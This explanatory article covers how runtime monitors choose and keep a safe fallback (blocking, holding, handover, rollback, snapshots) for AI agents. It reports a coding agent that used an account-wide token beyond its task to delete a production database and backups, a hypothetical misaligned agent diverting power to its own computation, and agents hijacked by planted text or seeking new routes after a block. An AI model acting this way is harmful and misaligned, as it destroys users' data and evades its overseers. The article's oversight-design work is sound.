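# Keeping a safe fallback action available to AI oversight systems

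## How a monitored AI agent runs out of safe actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other software or on machines. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes how the agent takes a goal in plain language, picks a tool call (a command to some outside program, such as "delete this file"), gets a result, and picks again until it has finished. In control engineering terms, the model is the controller and the software around it is the plant, the thing the controller acts on.

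Some tool calls, such as wiring a payment, cannot be undone. Developers therefore often place a runtime monitor between the agent and its tools. This is software that checks the agent's proposed actions as the agent runs and can allow, block or replace them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) formalises such a monitor as a gate with exactly those three decisions. The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) can respond to a plan in four ways: execute it, refuse it and halt, ask the user for approval, or send it back to the agent for repair.

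When an oversight system will not let an agent continue, it carries out another action or plan, called the fallback, because a refusal alone does not determine what happens next. The fallback may be as simple as stopping, or it may be a procedure with many steps, such as restoring a database. A monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching between the agent's action and the fallback together make up a safety filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea from control theory to language-model agents.

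Formal work on tool-using agents often assumes that a safe fallback is available. Baheri and Wei assume that a HALT action, which hands control to a person, is certain to lead to a safe resting state from any state that is not already unsafe. Under that assumption, a filter that permits only HALT always meets the risk limit, though they note that it is also useless. Ray treats a blocked action as having no external effect, so blocking can never turn a good history into a bad one, but acknowledges that this leaves out delays, retries and changes to the agent's memory. The assumption seems reasonable for an assistant that tidies files, since the files don't change while the agent is idle.

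Refusing to act fails as a safe fallback when the system the agent controls keeps moving. Pandya and colleagues describe an agent that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. They criticize existing guardrails for detecting danger without offering a way out of it. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, their filters, which include a trained recovery policy, balanced safety and task completion better than filters that only flag and block.

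### A database migration with a deadline

Office software can produce the same trap as the car. An agent might convert a company's database to a new format during a 60-minute maintenance window. Customers come back when the window closes, and a half-converted database at that moment counts as failure. The fallback is a full rollback to the old format. Each step of the conversion takes 4 minutes and adds 3 minutes to the rollback. In this version of the example, nothing unexpected happens, and every duration is exact and known in advance.

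After k steps, 60 − 4k minutes remain and the rollback takes 3k minutes. The rollback fits only if 60 − 4k ≥ 3k, which gives k ≤ 60/7, or about 8.6. The agent can take at most 8 steps and still have time to roll back.

| Steps completed | Minutes left | Minutes needed to undo | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 7 | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 9 | 24 | 27 | −3 |

Now suppose the monitor approves a step whenever there is enough time for a rollback when the agent asks. After eight steps, 28 minutes are left and the rollback needs 24, so the monitor approves the ninth. Four minutes later, 24 minutes are left and the rollback needs 27. The monitor follows its rule and refuses the tenth step, but this doesn't help, because a rollback started now would finish three minutes late and waiting would leave the database half-converted while time runs out. The only remaining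 option is to let the agent continue and hope it finishes in time, which means relying on the agent the monitor was there to check.

Each step reduces the spare time by seven minutes, because it takes four minutes to run and adds three minutes to the rollback. A step that begins with only four minutes to spare therefore leaves too little time to roll back. The monitor missed this because it checked the state before the step instead of the state after it. Examining the individual actions more closely would not have helped much either. Hossain and colleagues flag whether each step of a plan is irreversible, and their method would presumably mark all nine steps here as reversible, since each one alone takes only three minutes to undo. But whether the agent can still turn back depends on how much it has already done and how much time is left.

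### The same failure in model predictive control

Control engineers know this problem from model predictive control (MPC), a method that makes a new plan several steps ahead at every time step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes the procedure. The controller measures the system's current state and uses a model to predict the next N states for any candidate sequence of N inputs, where N is the planning horizon. It then picks the sequence that minimizes a cost function while keeping every predicted state and every input within its limits. It applies only the first input, then measures the state again at the next time step and repeats the calculation.

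Fink's example has two state variables, which one can read as the position and speed of a vehicle on a straight track, and one input, its acceleration. Each time step lasts 0.05 units, so that

new position = position + 0.05 × speed
new speed = speed + 0.05 × acceleration.

Position and speed must stay between −10 and 10, and acceleration between −20 and 20. The vehicle starts at position 7.3 and moves toward the limit at speed 10. Full braking removes 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of speed per step, so the vehicle takes ten steps to stop and covers about 2.75 units, almost exactly the 2.7 units it has left before the limit.

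Fink gives the controller a horizon of five steps, half the braking time. The objective penalizes large inputs, and a five-step plan can satisfy every limit without braking at full force from the start. The first five rounds of planning succeed, and the controller breaks no constraints. By the fifth, however, the last predicted state lies on the boundary, and in the sixth no permitted input keeps the vehicle inside it. The solver returns an error and the simulation stops.

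The controller lacked recursive feasibility, the property that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Fink restores it by requiring the last predicted state of each plan to lie in a set from which some permitted input always keeps the system inside the set. The old plan, minus its first step and with one more step added at the end, is then still available next time. In a second run from the same start, the controller brakes at the full −20 from the outset and never gets stuck.

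The migration monitor lacks recursive feasibility in this sense, since a safe plan exists after eight steps but after nine there is none that the monitor can carry out. In MPC, a single optimiser chooses both the next action and the plan behind it. A runtime monitor has a harder job because it does not control what the agent proposes, and the agent may have no plan for getting back, so the monitor has to keep track of the way back itself.

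### Which states still allow a recovery

The recoverable set consists of the states from which the chosen fallback, if started now, would still avoid failure. In the migration, these are the states where enough time remains to undo it.

There is a larger set that people easily confuse with it. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, use the term viability kernel for the states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever with probability 1. A state outside the kernel need not be a failure itself, but every course of action from it ends in failure sooner or later. Massiani and colleagues call the kernel the largest set that enables recursive feasibility. Pandya and colleagues express the same idea as a calculation. For each starting state, take the policy that keeps furthest from failure and record the closest it ever comes:

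V(state) = max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure).

Where V is negative, the best possible policy still fails.

The recoverable set is usually smaller than the viable set because it depends on one particular fallback. Suppose the migration has twelve steps. After nine, the last three would take 12 of the remaining 24 minutes, so the agent can still finish safely and the state is viable. But the rollback no longer fits in the time left, so the state is not recoverable. A monitor built on the recoverable set would halt the agent after eight steps, although the agent could have finished at minute 48. This is too strict in a way, but I think less so than it seems, because viability means only that some safe course exists, and an oversight system needs one that it can start.

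*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel problem in robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It defines a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the local safety check but leaves the robot's own policy with zero probability of completing the task safely, even if another controller could still do so. In one simulated search for an apple, the unaided policy failed with a safety cost of 23. A method that checked only local safety ended the episode early at a cost of 3, without the apple. The paper's method, which also scores the futures an action leaves open, reached the apple at a cost of 11. Across six test settings, it lowered the mean safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the unaided policy's. But it looks ahead only after an alarm, so it misses any dead end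 that doesn't raise one. Any monitor that saves compute by using a simpler check to decide when to look closer has the same weakness.

### Three ways to lose a fallback

In the migration and in Fink's simulation, the controller or agent reaches a state from which the fallback can no longer recover. The rollback works as well after the ninth step as before it, but by then there is too much to undo. A monitor can prevent this kind of loss because the monitor approves the actions that cause it.

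A fallback can also disappear because the world changes while the agent does nothing wrong. Another team's job might fill the disk space that the rollback needs. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare this to a puncture. An assurance at the start of a journey that a flat tyre is unlikely is no help once the tyre is flat. They criticise a family of methods in stochastic MPC, the variant for random disturbances. These methods require constraints to hold with a stated probability. When no plan works from the measured state, some of them plan from an imaginary state where one does. A monitor that estimates the rollback time only at the start of the window and never measures again makes much the same mistake.

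Finally, the fallback itself can fail. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting provider. The agent found an access token on the user's machine, valid for the whole account, and sent a single delete request with it. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. The request also deleted the backups.

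Accounts differ on what happened to those backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's statement that the call deleted all volume-level backups, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable in the interface, that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the customer has all its data back. Railway has an obvious interest in the milder account, but the recovery suggests that a usable copy survived somewhere. One request removed the data and cut off the customer's ordinary way of restoring it. A monitor that permitted deletions because backups existed would have approved that request. Railway has since extended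 the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface and now delays the deletion of backups too.

### Disturbances

Fink's vehicle starts at the edge of the states from which a plan exists, and he notes that a slight change in the starting state could leave it without one. In real systems, disturbances cause such changes all the time. A disturbance is anything outside the monitor's choice that moves the system away from its predicted course, such as a conversion step that takes six minutes, a gust of wind, or a server that stops responding.

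Massiani and colleagues trained simulated agents with a reward for keeping their choice of actions varied. They found that the agents stayed further from the constraints, which helped them cope with random errors in their actions but made them slower to reach the goal. How much distance is enough depends on the kind of disturbance.

A bounded disturbance has a known maximum size, so a designer can plan for the worst case and, as Fiacchini and colleagues explain, keep recursive feasibility by tightening the constraints in advance. An unbounded disturbance has no maximum size and, given enough time, will almost surely push the state out of any bounded region, which is why *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its safety statements to a finite horizon. With a heavy-tailed disturbance, the probability of extreme values falls roughly as a power of their size, not exponentially.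 The exponent is called the tail index. With an index of 2, a delay of more than 40 minutes is about a quarter as likely as one of more than 20. An adversarial disturbance comes from someone who chooses it to make the fallback fail, so its frequency in past logs is a poor guide to when it will happen next.

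## Choosing between stopping, holding and handing over to a person

An oversight system's simplest response to a bad action is to block it and do nothing else. It can also hold, which means actively keeping things as they are, the way a robot arm's motors keep a bottle in the air. Or it can hand over, which means asking a person what to do and waiting for an answer. These responses depend on different things and fail in different ways, though people tend to call all of them "stopping the AI".

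### Rules that blocking can never break

The case for plain blocking is stronger than the speeding car example suggests. Ray proves that there is a large class of rules that plain blocking can never break, whatever the agent proposes.

Ray records what happens as a sequence of actions called a trace. When the monitor blocks an action, its place in the trace is taken by a no-op, an action with no effect on the outside world. Ray then deletes the no-ops, which leaves only the agent's external effects, such as emails sent, payments made and files changed. A policy is a set of permitted effect sequences. It is a safety policy if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing the agent does could put the sequence right. "Never send one recipient more than $1,000 in a day" is a safety policy because the payment that crosses the limit is the violation.

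Write c for the trace so far, ⊥ for a no-op and ext(c) for the effects that remain once the no-ops are gone. Then

ext(c followed by ⊥) = ext(c).

Blocking a request doesn't change the effects so far, so if they were good before the block, they still are. Suppose the agent has sent a recipient $700 today and asks to send $400 more, which would exceed the daily limit. If the monitor blocks the payment, the total stays at $700 and a later request for $300 can still go through. The monitor could block every request from now on without breaking the limit.

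Theorem 1 in Ray's paper builds on this. It concerns a monitor that must decide before each action takes effect, since nobody can recall the action afterwards. Ray asks two things of this monitor. It must be sound, so that no stream of proposals gets a bad effect sequence past it. It must also be transparent, so that it never blocks or changes anything a compliant agent does. According to the theorem, a monitor can do both exactly when the policy is a safety policy and the monitor's memory, made up of stored values and counters, is enough to tell good sequences from bad ones. (The policy must also permit something, or the agent would be in breach before it started.)

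One half of the proof constructs a monitor that tracks the effects so far and blocks exactly those actions that would make the sequence bad. A blocked action leaves the record unchanged, so the sequence never becomes bad, and a compliant agent never proposes an action that the monitor would block. For the other half, suppose that some sequence violates the policy, but at no definite point. Every finite beginning of that sequence could still continue in a way that satisfies the policy, so a transparent monitor has to allow each step, and therefore the whole violation.

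The theorem assumes that the monitor gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. Even so, the result is strong for such a simple fallback. It holds even if an attacker writes the proposals, and the monitor needs no model of the outside world, no forecast of the agent's next move and no recovery procedure. For an agent that drafts emails or pays bills under a spending limit, designers should have to justify using anything more elaborate than blocking.

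The step that makes the proof work also causes the weakness. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that decides in advance cannot enforce this rule, because nobody can take back a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it.

Deadlines are a more common problem. Deleting the no-ops also removes the record of how long the system waited, so ten idle minutes and ten idle hours leave the same effect sequence. In the database migration, for example, a rule might forbid any action after the window closes unless the database is whole. A monitor can satisfy this rule by blocking everything after the ninth step. The trace then contains no forbidden action, but the database is still half-converted when customers return.

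### A block can change what the agent tries next

Ray's caveat about delays, retries and the agent's memory also matters because the agent may respond to a block. Ray describes two systems that have equally accurate monitors and look identical until something is blocked. After a block, one agent finishes quietly, while the other proposes a new violation. A designer can't tell from recordings of unmonitored runs which of the two systems they have.

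Ray tested whether this happens in practice by running a small language-model agent with and without a monitor on tasks in which planted text tries to hijack the agent. One monitor blocked 78% of tool calls. It cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. A lighter monitor, which blocked 12% of calls in the main runs, did much worse on the matched tasks, where 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it.

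Some of those 22 may be chance differences between runs, but Ray takes them as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. They don't contradict Theorem 1, because these monitors relied on language models that make mistakes, so a new attempt had a chance of getting through. But they mean a designer can't estimate the benefit of blocking by counting bad actions in old logs and assuming each block removes one.

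### What carries on when the agent stops

Blocking an agent may not stop what it has already started. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares how people halt escalators, chemical plants, trains and AI agents, and describes six scenarios in which a stop fails. In one, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. Perez uses the case to show that the person best placed to act may lack the permissions to do so. A monitor that only blocked the agent's next command would also fail here, because the oven would stay on.

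In another scenario, a misaligned agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. When someone halts the agent, the plants stay down. Capacity takes days to return, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. Although the agent is imaginary, people do depend on desalination, and Perez notes that a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. A useful fallback here would have to keep the water running, perhaps by returning the plants to a fixed power schedule that needs no agent.

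Stopping a moving machine can itself be dangerous. An escalator's emergency button stops it at once and can injure riders if someone presses it needlessly, so ordinary stops use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. Braking a car carries a similar risk. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) summarises a recall of 1,194 driverless systems made by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up from behind, which made a crash more likely.

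In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. As Perez explains, cutting the power abruptly can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operator was trying to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Where a train stops also matters. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but elsewhere it only alerts the driver, who may continue to a platform where people can get off safely.

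Half-finished office work can be as hard to leave alone as a machine in motion. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. Someone must finish this work or undo it, and undoing it requires advance preparation.

### Holding, and how long a hold lasts

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared stopping with holding on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. They wanted to forbid one task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, without impairing the robot's other skills.

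A simple test of such a ban starts the robot from its initial position and checks that it doesn't do the task. Liu and colleagues made the test harder by letting the original model begin the forbidden task and then giving control to the retrained model partway through. They tried an early takeover, ten control steps after the gripper first closed, and a later one, halfway between that point and the end of the task.

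Several bans that had looked sound failed this test. One of the comparison methods trained the robot to refuse by returning its arm to the home position. Starting from the initial position, this robot never turned on a stove it was forbidden to use, but when it took over midway through the task, it turned the stove on every time. With the wine bottle, the same method never put the bottle on the rack, but it dropped the bottle in 65% of midway takeovers. A test that checked only whether the robot had left the forbidden task undone would have counted those drops as successes.

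Liu and colleagues propose a method that teaches the robot to hold. In recorded demonstrations of the forbidden task, they replace each arm movement with a command to stay still. The gripper keeps doing what it was doing, so a closed gripper stays closed. The robot then learns from these altered recordings and from unaltered recordings of the permitted tasks.

After a takeover, the original model completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs, averaged over three groups of tasks. Once trained to hold, it did so in 1.3% of runs, with no recorded drops or falls. Success on permitted tasks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points in any group.

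The researchers also tried teaching the hold only on the part of each recording before the gripper closed. These robots obeyed the ban when they started the task from the beginning, but after a takeover they completed the forbidden task in 100% of runs in one group and 98.7% in another. Spreading the same number of training examples over the whole task reduced this to 0.6% in both groups. The robot had to practise its fallback in the situations where it would need it, which training only on the start of the task did not cover.

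The record of no incidents is less impressive than it sounds because Liu and colleagues chose tasks that suited holding. Before training, they checked that a scripted hold would prevent both the forbidden outcome and any accident, and they left out tasks where it would not. The results therefore show that a robot can learn to hold when holding is the right response. They come from one type of robot model, trained once per task and never tested on a physical robot. The researchers think a robot handling an unstable object may need to do something else, such as put the object down.

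Holding also became less reliable over time on one task. On four tasks that involved placing a bowl, the researchers doubled the observation time after a midway takeover from 220 actions to 440. The completion rate for the forbidden task rose from 6.9% to 9.4%, with all completions on a single task. On that task, the share of runs in which the gripper was still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. On the other three, the gripper held the bowl to the end of every run. Any hold needs a time limit, and a half-minute test gives little evidence of how well a hold will work over the next half hour.

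A hold can also fail because someone removes what it depends on. Perez describes how this happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

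The firefighters responded correctly to a burning locomotive, but their response released the train's brakes. Similarly, an oversight system that revokes a misbehaving agent's credentials could stop a service if the process that keeps the service running uses the same credentials.

### Choosing the wrong fallback

A system with more than one fallback needs a rule for choosing between them, and the rule can fail even when each fallback works. Cruise's cars had a series of fallbacks for technical faults, each less demanding than the one before. A car with a minor fault could drive back to the depot, and a car with a worse one would pull over. If the main driving system was partly lost, the car would slow down while avoiding places like intersections, and if it was lost entirely, the car would stop in its lane. After a collision, separate software chose between pulling over and staying put,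 based on what the car had hit, where and how hard.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The most detailed account of what followed is a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The car braked, hit her at just under 19 mph and stopped less than two seconds later. Its fallback would have worked if the car had stayed there.

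At the moment of impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The rule for this kind of side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again almost at once, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet before a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop.

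Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote that the car would have stayed where it was with the new version. Exponent adds that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

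Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a crash, since it clears the road. But it is also a new action with its own risks, and it depends on knowing what is around the car just after a collision, when the sensors may be at their worst. Staying put depends on much less. Pulling over by mistake can also do more harm. A car that wrongly stays put blocks a lane and may get hit from behind, but one that wrongly pulls over may do so with a person underneath it. If the system can't tell which situation it is in, it should choose the fallback whose mistakes do the least harm. That fallback won't always be stopping, as the recall over unexpected braking shows.

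### Handing over to a person

In practice, after a handover the system stays in whatever state the agent left it in until the person answers, so the handover is only as safe as that state. In some formal models, handover is instead a guaranteed route to safety, as with Baheri and Wei's HALT action.

The person may also respond too late or give the wrong answer. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received alarms, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate, and the gas release killed four workers. Trained people with clear instructions can also fail to act. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

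Even with people who always answer correctly, there may be too few of them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent asks for help once in an eight-hour shift, and each answer takes a person five minutes. The average number of people busy is

1,000 × 5 / 480 ≈ 10.4.

The company employs 12 people for this. If requests come in at random times, the average wait is less than two minutes, and handover would seem to work well in a test on an ordinary day.

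Now suppose that something makes 500 agents ask at once. Clearing the queue takes

500 × 5 / 12 ≈ 208 minutes,

or about 3.5 hours, even if no new requests arrive. If the usual requests do keep coming, they take up 10.4 of the 12 people. The other 1.6 need more than 26 hours to work through the backlog. To answer all 500 requests within ten minutes, the company would need 250 people, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

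The ordinary figures apply only when the agents need help at unrelated times. A shared cause, such as a failed server or a faulty update, makes them need help at the same time, which is also likely to be when the answers matter most.

A version of this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025) and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what its driverless taxis did. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks for confirmation that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. So many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune described cars that stopped in the middle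 of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays, so nobody can check the arithmetic above against the real queue. The company stresses that the outage was the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible, though it has an obvious interest in that explanation. Still, its account has the main features of the example. The confirmation system had worked in smaller outages, but then one event made many cars request confirmation at the same time, and some of them waited where a stationary car was a hazard.

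Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests for human checks, but it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Another option would be for each car to find a safe place to wait before requesting a check. This would help even if something other than a power cut caused the next spike in requests.

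### How long the system can afford to wait

Before relying on a handover, a designer can compare three durations. Let W be the longest wait for an answer, A the time it takes to carry the answer out, and S the time until the present state leads to harm. The handover works only if

W + A ≤ S.

In the migration, after k steps, S is the 60 − 4k minutes left in the window. If the answer may be "roll back", A is 3k minutes, so the wait can last at most 60 − 7k minutes. After seven steps, this is 11 minutes, which is enough for a five-minute answer if someone is free to give it. After eight steps, it is 4 minutes, which is too short for a person who needs five minutes to think, even if they start immediately.

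With a queue of 3.5 hours, the database can't safely be left in any half-converted state while the oversight system waits for an answer. The system has to either get the answer before the first step or roll the database back and then ask. If it rolls back, the company loses its maintenance window, but the old database works, so the question can wait until the next day if necessary.

The oversight system also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Perez quotes an example from an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which covers detonators, small explosive charges that crews put on the rails to warn the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed with caution, and had to treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal. The equivalent for the migration is a timer that starts the rollback if nobody has answered within 11 minutes of the seventh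 step.

Confirming that the request has arrived also helps. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An AI agent that gets no response may also start looking for another way to finish its task, which is another reason to keep blocking its actions until the question is settled.

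### A short test for choosing a fallback

A designer can choose a fallback by answering five questions:

1. If the agent does nothing more, how long does the situation stay acceptable? If the answer is "indefinitely", blocking is enough.
2. If not, which state can the system safely wait in for longer than the longest plausible delay, and can the oversight system reach that state without the agent's help?
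3. What does staying in that state depend on, and could the emergency itself take it away?
4. If the system misjudges the situation, which fallback does the least harm?
5. How many agents might need the same fallback, or the same people, at once?

The answers for some of the cases above might look like this:

| Situation | How long doing nothing is acceptable | Fallback | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
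| Agent paying bills under a daily limit | Until the next bill is due | Block, then ask | An urgent payment stuck in the queue |
| Migration after seven steps | 11 minutes | Ask with a timer, then roll back | A rollback that runs slower than planned |
| Robot arm holding a bottle | Not at all if the gripper relaxes | Hold, then put the bottle down | A slipping grip |
| Driverless taxi approaching a dark junction | Until it blocks traffic | Pull over, then ask | A person or obstacle the sensors miss |
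| Agent allocating power to desalination plants | Until stored water runs out | Return to a fixed power schedule | A schedule that only the agent can run |

For the bill-paying agent, the first answer changes with the date. Blocking is safe for most of the month, but on the day the rent is due, leaving a request unanswered can do harm even though the agent has broken no rule.

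## Keeping an agent's actions undoable

An oversight system can undo a change only if the earlier state was saved. Before an action runs, the system copies whatever the action is about to change, and it restores the copy if it later rejects the result. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes this one of four principles for agent security. The software that captures the old state runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify, so the copy exists even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

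An oversight system needs more than a log of commands to undo an agent's actions. Suppose an agent changes a customer's delivery address. The command contains the new address, but the system needs the old one to restore the record. It also needs to identify which record changed and confirm whether the change went through. Even then, it can't bring back a parcel that has already left for the wrong house.

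### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. It addresses users who change their instructions halfway through a task, but the same problem arises when a monitor has to undo an agent's actions.

| Class | Meaning | Example tool call | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Read a file | Nothing to undo |
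| Reversible | Another action cancels it exactly | Create a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a later action leaves an acceptable state | Book a ticket | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Delete the only copy of some data | No way back |

The first label is unfortunate because programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a flag is idempotent in that sense, but it changes something and may need undoing.

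Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Creating a file is reversible unless it overwrites an older file of the same name, and deleting one is irreversible only if no copy exists. A tool's classification, if made in advance, can therefore be wrong when the agent calls it. Designers can also make an action reversible by changing the tool. For example, STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

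Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall into the first two classes. The ratio is a poor guide to safety because it counts tools rather than calls. An agent with nineteen harmless tools and one that wires money scores 0.95, even if its first call wires money.

Their rule for how far to turn back is more useful. It returns the agent to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what is now wanted. Stopping later leaves the conflict in place, and they assume that going back further never reduces the combined burden of compensation and lost work. In a test with simulated tools and tasks of 12 to 15 steps, this rule discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A language model graded the results almost equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of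 5.

### Context, files and the outside world

An agent's actions affect its context (the text the model works from), local files and processes, and outside parties such as customers and banks. Undoing the effects on one of these does not undo the effects on the others. If the oversight system cuts the last ten turns from the conversation, the files the agent wrote are still there and the emails it sent are still in people's inboxes.

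Zhai and colleagues treat the context as the easy part to undo, since one can always cut off the later text. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that cutting the text may not be enough, because the server that runs the model can keep a cache of intermediate results from text it has already processed. In an audit of 63 cases, cached results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session's cache after the attempt ends.

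### Snapshots

AgentRewind, a system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves a snapshot, or full copy, of the agent's context and working directory together, so that the two always match. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The system restores the context and directory to that point and adds the summary to the context. It reads the earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so an email sent before that point isn't sent again.

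Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 software engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent saw only the first requirement it had missed, and a run ended when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
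| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety model blocking risky actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images, six of which had been deliberately corrupted as test files. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the original contents. An agent that started again got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and failed after 26 restarts. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue program ran, which recovered the files and kept the repairs.

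When the researchers restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% of an agent that never rewound, probably because the agent was working from a description that no longer matched the files. Restoring the files without the context gave 65.9%. An oversight system that rewinds only the conversation can therefore do more harm than one that rewinds nothing.

These results measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, and the agent chose when to rewind. A monitor could use the same snapshots, but it would need its own trigger for rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues report that the snapshots leave out network requests, outside services, files containing secrets, empty folders and most file permissions. If an agent made a private file readable to everyone, rewinding would presumably not undo the change.

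Snapshots work badly for anything that others are also using. Restoring a shop's database to its state at two o'clock also erases every order placed since then. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a single task may touch local files, a database and a web service, and that aborting one agent must not undo another's work. It proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records, so that the software in charge can reverse only that task's changes. The software would use a snapshot where a system keeps versions and a compensating action where it doesn't.

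### Staging

Snapshots can't restore outside systems, such as another company's bank account, so the easiest way to keep actions that affect them undoable is to delay those actions. Staging means holding an action in a buffer and checking it before it takes effect. For example, an email that waits ten minutes in an outbox can be cancelled during that time. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which such a buffer reduced irreversible mistakes, and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way.

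Staging doesn't work when the next step needs the result of the held action. For example, an agent can't choose a hotel for the right dates until the airline confirms the flight. Once the buffer releases an action, that action is also as hard to undo as it would have been without staging. It helps to put the irreversible steps last, after the agent has finished everything that might reveal a mistake.

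### Compensation in reverse order

When neither a snapshot nor a delay is possible, the remaining option is compensation, which means taking a new action to make up for one that cannot be exactly reversed. The standard way to organise this is the saga pattern, from a 1987 database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

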